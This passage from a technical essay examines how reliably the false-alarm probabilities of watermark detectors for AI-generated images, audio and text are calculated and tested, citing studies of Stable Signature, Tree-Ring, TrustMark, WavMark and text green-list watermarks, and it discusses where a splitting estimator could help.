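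Their probabilities are also averages over all keys and pirated copies, whereas a seller who has found one copy needs the probability for that copy and key. Numerical calculation could in principle provide this too, because once the copy and key are fixed, each position adds one of two known values to an innocent customer's score, with known probabilities. The splitting estimator is more useful when the score is not a simple sum. For example, one of Meerwald and Furon's scores is the highest of several sums, one for each possible number of colluders. The Fourier method does not apply directly to such a score, but the splitting estimator works without changes.

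## What carries over to detectors of AI-generated content

A social network that labels AI-generated images has to run its detector on everything its users post, including real photographs. For every billion unmarked images, a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁶ leads to about 1,000 wrong flags on average, and a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ leads to 0.1. People shared 3.2 billion images a day online in 2020, according to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025), a thesis that Furon co-supervised. Confirming a probability below 10⁻¹⁰ by counting false alarms would take 30 billion unmarked images without a single one, or more than nine days of that traffic.

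Furon and three colleagues returned to this problem in *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a way to steer an image generator towards images that an existing watermark detector recognises. In an appendix, they check whether the formulas behind several well-known detectors give the right false-alarm probabilities.

### Fixed keys and random keys

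A detector compares an image with a secret key, and a probability can refer to chance in either of them. Gesny and colleagues distinguish two definitions:

- P(s(X, u) > τ), where the key u is fixed and the unmarked image X is random
- P(s(x, U) > τ), where the unmarked image x is fixed and the key U is random

The fixed-key probability is the share of unmarked images that the detector flags when using the service's key. A platform can use it to estimate how many wrong flags to expect. Calculating it requires a realistic statistical model of unmarked images.

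The random-key probability is the share of possible keys that would flag one particular image. It matters when someone disputes a single result and asks how likely it was that a key chosen without regard to their photograph would flag it. It also suits systems that give each customer a different key. This probability is much easier to calculate because the designer knows exactly how the keys are drawn. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content, uses a definition of this type. The definition limits the false-alarm probability for any fixed piece of content, which rules out a detector that is accurate on average but flags one kind of content far too often.

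If the threshold τ is set to the score of the image being tested, either definition gives a p-value, the probability that unwatermarked content would score at least as high. The detector flags the image if the p-value is below the permitted false-alarm probability.

A particular key can have a high false-alarm rate even when the random-key probability is low. Suppose there are a million possible keys, one of which flags every image while the others flag none. The random-key probability is then 10⁻⁶ for every image, but a service that drew the bad key would flag everything.

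A service that draws its key at random is unlikely to get such a bad key. If the random-key probability is at most 10⁻¹⁰ for every image, Markov's inequality implies that at most one key in 10,000 has a fixed-key probability of 10⁻⁶ or higher. This argument doesn't apply if someone chooses a bad key on purpose.

### Three decoders and a million images

Gesny and colleagues tested the decoders of the published watermarks Stable Signature, TrustMark and VideoSeal. Each decoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of M numbers (48 for Stable Signature and 256 for VideoSeal). For zero-bit detection, the score is the normalized correlation between this list and the secret vector. If the outputs for unmarked images are equally likely to point in any direction, the false-alarm probability at a positive threshold is half the value given by the formula for the 20-feature test of 2008,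 with M in place of L. It is half because these detectors respond to only one of the two opposite cones.

The researchers ran the three decoders on a million images from the ELSA-D3 dataset. None met the assumption, because their outputs had averages far from zero, strong correlations or both. But when the researchers compared the images with ten random secret vectors and pooled the ten million scores, the false-alarm rate seemed to match the formula.

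They then built a deliberately bad key from the signs of the average output. Unmarked images already tend to point in that direction, so about 1% of them exceeded a threshold meant to give a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁶. On a billion unmarked images, that would be ten million false alarms instead of 1,000. The same key makes the watermark look very robust, because even a badly damaged mark passes the threshold. A dishonest designer could therefore use it to do well in a benchmark.

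The remedy, which the inventors of Stable Signature had already used, is called whitening. It subtracts the average output b and then removes the correlations, so that every output has variance 1:

φ_w(x) = L⁻¹(φ(x) − b)

Here φ(x) is the decoder's original output, and L is a matrix for which LLᵀ equals the covariance matrix of the outputs. The researchers estimated b and L from the ELSA-D3 images. They then tested the whitened decoders on those images and on a million photographs from the MIRFLICKR collection. With whitening, the observed false-alarm probabilities agreed with the formula, even for the bad key. The MIRFLICKR result is the stronger evidence because the whitening had not been fitted to those photographs.

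Gesny and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement extends only to about 10⁻⁶. At that level, a million images produce one false alarm on average, which is too few for a precise comparison. They describe the agreement as well within the margin of error, but for a million images and 95% confidence, their margin is about 0.0014 at every probability, more than a thousand times larger than 10⁻⁶. The test is more informative at 10⁻⁴, where about 100 false alarms are expected.

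Whitening also corrects only the averages, variances and correlations of the outputs. Even when these are correct, extreme scores could still occur more often than the formula predicts.

### Results below one in a million

The paper reports detection results at false-alarm probabilities far outside the tested range. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the new method combined with Stable Signature's decoder detected 98% to 99% of watermarked images, averaged over several common edits. With VideoSeal's decoder and unedited images generated by Stable Diffusion 2, it detected 90% at a stated probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁵.

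These probabilities come from the formula. For a fixed key, they are extrapolated from 10⁻⁶ by between four and almost 150 orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked the formula in that range. They are much better founded as probabilities for a randomly chosen key. If the secret vector is equally likely to point in any direction, the formula is exact for every image, so the distribution of images doesn't matter.

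Even then, the probability depends on how the service draws its key. VideoSeal can use any of 2²⁵⁶ binary messages as its secret vector. If the service picks one at random, the random-key probability for a given score is at least 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, because the message that produced the score always reaches it. For Stable Signature's 48-bit messages, the minimum is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. A probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁵ therefore requires keys drawn from a much larger set.

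### Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading

Some watermarking methods hide the mark in the seed, the array of random Gaussian numbers from which an image generator starts. To find the mark, the detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate the seed.

Tree-Ring, published in 2023, places a secret pattern of rings in the seed's Fourier transform. Its detector measures the distance between this pattern and the transform of the recovered seed. Its designers calculated p-values by assuming that seeds recovered from unmarked images consist of independent Gaussian numbers.

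Gesny and colleagues found two errors in the original calculation. It treated all the values in the Fourier transform of an array of real numbers as independent, although half of them determine the other half, so the p-values were wrong even for perfectly Gaussian seeds. Valid p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 1% of unmarked images fall below 0.01. Correcting the symmetry error gave valid p-values for simulated seeds, but not for seeds recovered from 1,300 real images. Those seeds were not Gaussian, and their p-values were abnormally low, so a detector using them would raise too many false alarms.

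The researchers could still calculate Tree-Ring's random-key probability. They kept the recovered seed fixed and treated the values in the rings as random, which gives the score a known distribution. A numerical method from 1962 computes the tail of that distribution as accurately as needed. They could not repair the detector of RoBIN, a related watermark, and left it out of their comparison.

Gaussian Shading avoids Tree-Ring's problem by converting the recovered seed into bits with a stream cipher. This encryption method combines data with a random-looking sequence generated from a key. Gesny and colleagues consider it safe to treat the resulting bits as fair coin flips when the image is unmarked. The number of bits that match the secret message then follows a binomial distribution. With 256 bits, the probability of 147 or more matches is about 1%.

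They accept this p-value as sound for random images too, but the randomness comes from the cipher. A service that used the same cipher sequence for every image would flip the same bits each time and leave any correlations between those bits in place. Testing the actual key on unmarked images would still be sensible.

### Thresholds based on small samples

Designers without a reliable formula often set the threshold from the scores of a sample of unmarked images, which can be inaccurate when the sample is small. The October 2026 benchmark *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* used 100 images to set thresholds for a false-alarm probability of 1%, so each threshold depended on the one or two highest scores. On 500 other images, the actual rates for five methods were between 1.7% (Tree-Ring) and 3.4% (PRC). With thresholds set on 500 images and tested on others, the average rates were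 between 0.8% and 1.2%.

They also measured false alarms separately for 100 keys in two other methods, T2SMark and TAG-WM. The rates ranged from 0 to 2.83%. Much of this spread is chance, since a rate of 1% means only six false alarms in the 600 images tested per key. They found no clear evidence that the keys differed for T2SMark, but did find evidence for TAG-WM under four of the eight image conditions, such as JPEG compression.

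Extrapolation is riskier still. *ShapeMark* (2026) sets a threshold for a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁶ by fitting a curve to the scores of 10,000 unmarked images. A sample of that size has about a 1% chance of containing even one false alarm at that threshold. *ShapeMark* acknowledges that the threshold depends on the fitted curve and recommends using more unmarked images before real use.

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, calculated that supporting a false-alarm probability of even 10⁻³ requires 3,688 independent images without a false alarm. They used the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which is stricter than the simpler 3/n rule, which gives 3,000. Compressed or cropped copies of the same image did not count as independent. With their own 85 images, they could show only that the probability was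 below 4.2%, even when no false alarm occurred.

Testing 85 unmarked images was enough to reveal a problem with TrustMark's standard detector, which reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of them, depending on the variant. The researchers tested each image in its original form and after three common edits. The detector accepts any sequence of bits that its error-correcting code can repair into a valid message, and the code can sometimes repair the bits read from an unmarked image.

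The false alarms disappeared when Kazempourradi and colleagues required at least 74 of the 100 bits to match a particular expected message. If the bits are independent and fair, an unmarked image has a probability of 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ of matching that well. They also compared the bits from unmarked images with 50 random messages, and the closest match for any TrustMark variant was 71 bits. But a comparison with random messages would probably miss a message that happens to follow the decoder's bias. Gesny and colleagues' ten random vectors have the same weakness.

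### Audio and text

Fernandez found a similar bias in WavMark, an audio watermark that reads 32 bits from each second of speech. The decoder read too many zeros: its outputs for 10,000 genuine recordings were centred around 0.38, when they should have averaged 0.5. If the hidden message is all zeros, the true false-alarm probability is much higher than the binomial formula predicts. Whitening is not an option because WavMark's embedder and decoder work jointly, so the designers would have to retrain the system.

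AudioSeal, which Fernandez helped develop, has no mathematically grounded p-value. Fernandez recommends it for filtering suspicious recordings and warns against treating its result as proof.

In one common method of watermarking text, the secret key and the preceding words determine a "green list" containing, for example, a quarter of the vocabulary. The watermark makes the language model choose green words more often, and the detector counts them. Early detectors used a Gaussian approximation to convert the count into a p-value, and researchers had checked the false-alarm probability on only about 500 texts.

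In 2023, Fernandez, Furon and three colleagues tested such detectors in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, which became a chapter of the thesis. They ran the detectors on 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten keys, giving a million results per setting. False alarms were much more common than the Gaussian formula predicted, so the researchers replaced the formula with exact distributions, such as the binomial distribution for the number of green words.

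This was not enough, because repeated phrases produce the same green list each time, so the detector counts the same coincidence repeatedly. An ordinary list of insect species received a p-value of 10⁻²¹. The researchers solved this by scoring each combination of a word and its preceding words only once. The observed rates then matched the theory almost perfectly, except in a variant that ignores the preceding words.

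Recent papers still run large tests of this kind. *TextSeal* (2026) reports well-calibrated false-alarm probabilities on a million Wikipedia passages. *DenMark* (2026), which presents a watermark for diffusion language models, tests each of 100 keys separately. At a nominal false-alarm probability of 1%, the measured rate averaged about 0.6% across keys for both language models tested, and reached 0.98% for the worst key. A service with a single key needs this check, but *DenMark* ran it at a probability 10,000 times higher than 10⁻⁶.

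Other recent results are less reassuring. *ChainMark* (2026) compared five ways of setting a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. Only one came close, at 1.17%, and it relied on the measured spread of scores from unwatermarked text. The others gave rates of 2% to 5% or made the detector miss watermarked text. In *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate gave rates between 2.4% and 8.6% across 20 random splits of the data.

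### Where splitting could help

No one appears to have published a test of the splitting estimator on a watermark detector for AI-generated content, so its usefulness there can only be inferred. The closest precedent is *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), which uses splitting to estimate how often a neural network fails on inputs from a specified distribution. Splitting can therefore work with a score computed by a neural network. The difficulty is that the estimator has to draw particles from the distribution of unmarked content and modify them in a way that preserves that distribution.

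Random keys meet both requirements. The image would stay fixed, and each particle would be a secret vector. For Gaussian vectors, the program could use the same modification as in 2008, and for binary ones it could redraw some of the bits. For decoders such as VideoSeal's, this would take little computation, since the neural network needs to process the image only once.

For most of the detectors that Gesny and colleagues studied, however, a formula or an accurate numerical method already gives the random-key probability. They mention Monte Carlo simulation as an option when no formula exists, and splitting could extend it to much smaller probabilities. Splitting might be useful for a detector that tries several alignments of an image and keeps the highest score.

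Another candidate is a text detector in the thesis that weights each word according to the probability the language model gave it. This is the best test in theory, but its p-value has no simple formula. The researchers used a Chernoff bound without knowing how close it was to the true value. Splitting could measure the difference. A Fourier calculation like Simone and Škorić's might also work, because the score is a sum of independent terms. Either method would give the probability for a randomly chosen key and would not certify the key in use.

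Estimating the fixed-key probability would require particles that are images, but real photographs have no known distribution for the simulation to preserve. If a program repeatedly changed the brightness or cropping of photographs and kept those with the highest scores, it could end up with images that no one would take. Simulating whitened features instead would avoid this problem, but if the program assumed that all directions were equally likely, it would only reproduce the formula's answer, including any error.

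Generated images are easier to handle because their seeds are Gaussian by design. With the key and the text prompt fixed, each particle could be a seed. The program would modify the seed slightly, generate an unmarked image and compute its score. To estimate a false-alarm probability of 10⁻¹⁰, a run with 2,000 particles would need about 68,000 images, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need 10¹² for a relative standard deviation of 10%. The estimate could still be wrong if very different kinds of images trigger the detector and some of those kinds disappear from the population early.

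Such an estimate would cover only unmarked images from that generator and prompt. If it were unexpectedly high, the service would have reason to think its key may be unsafe, and the highest-scoring images would show what kind of content triggers the detector. A low estimate would be little evidence of how the detector treats real photographs, which a platform most needs to avoid flagging.
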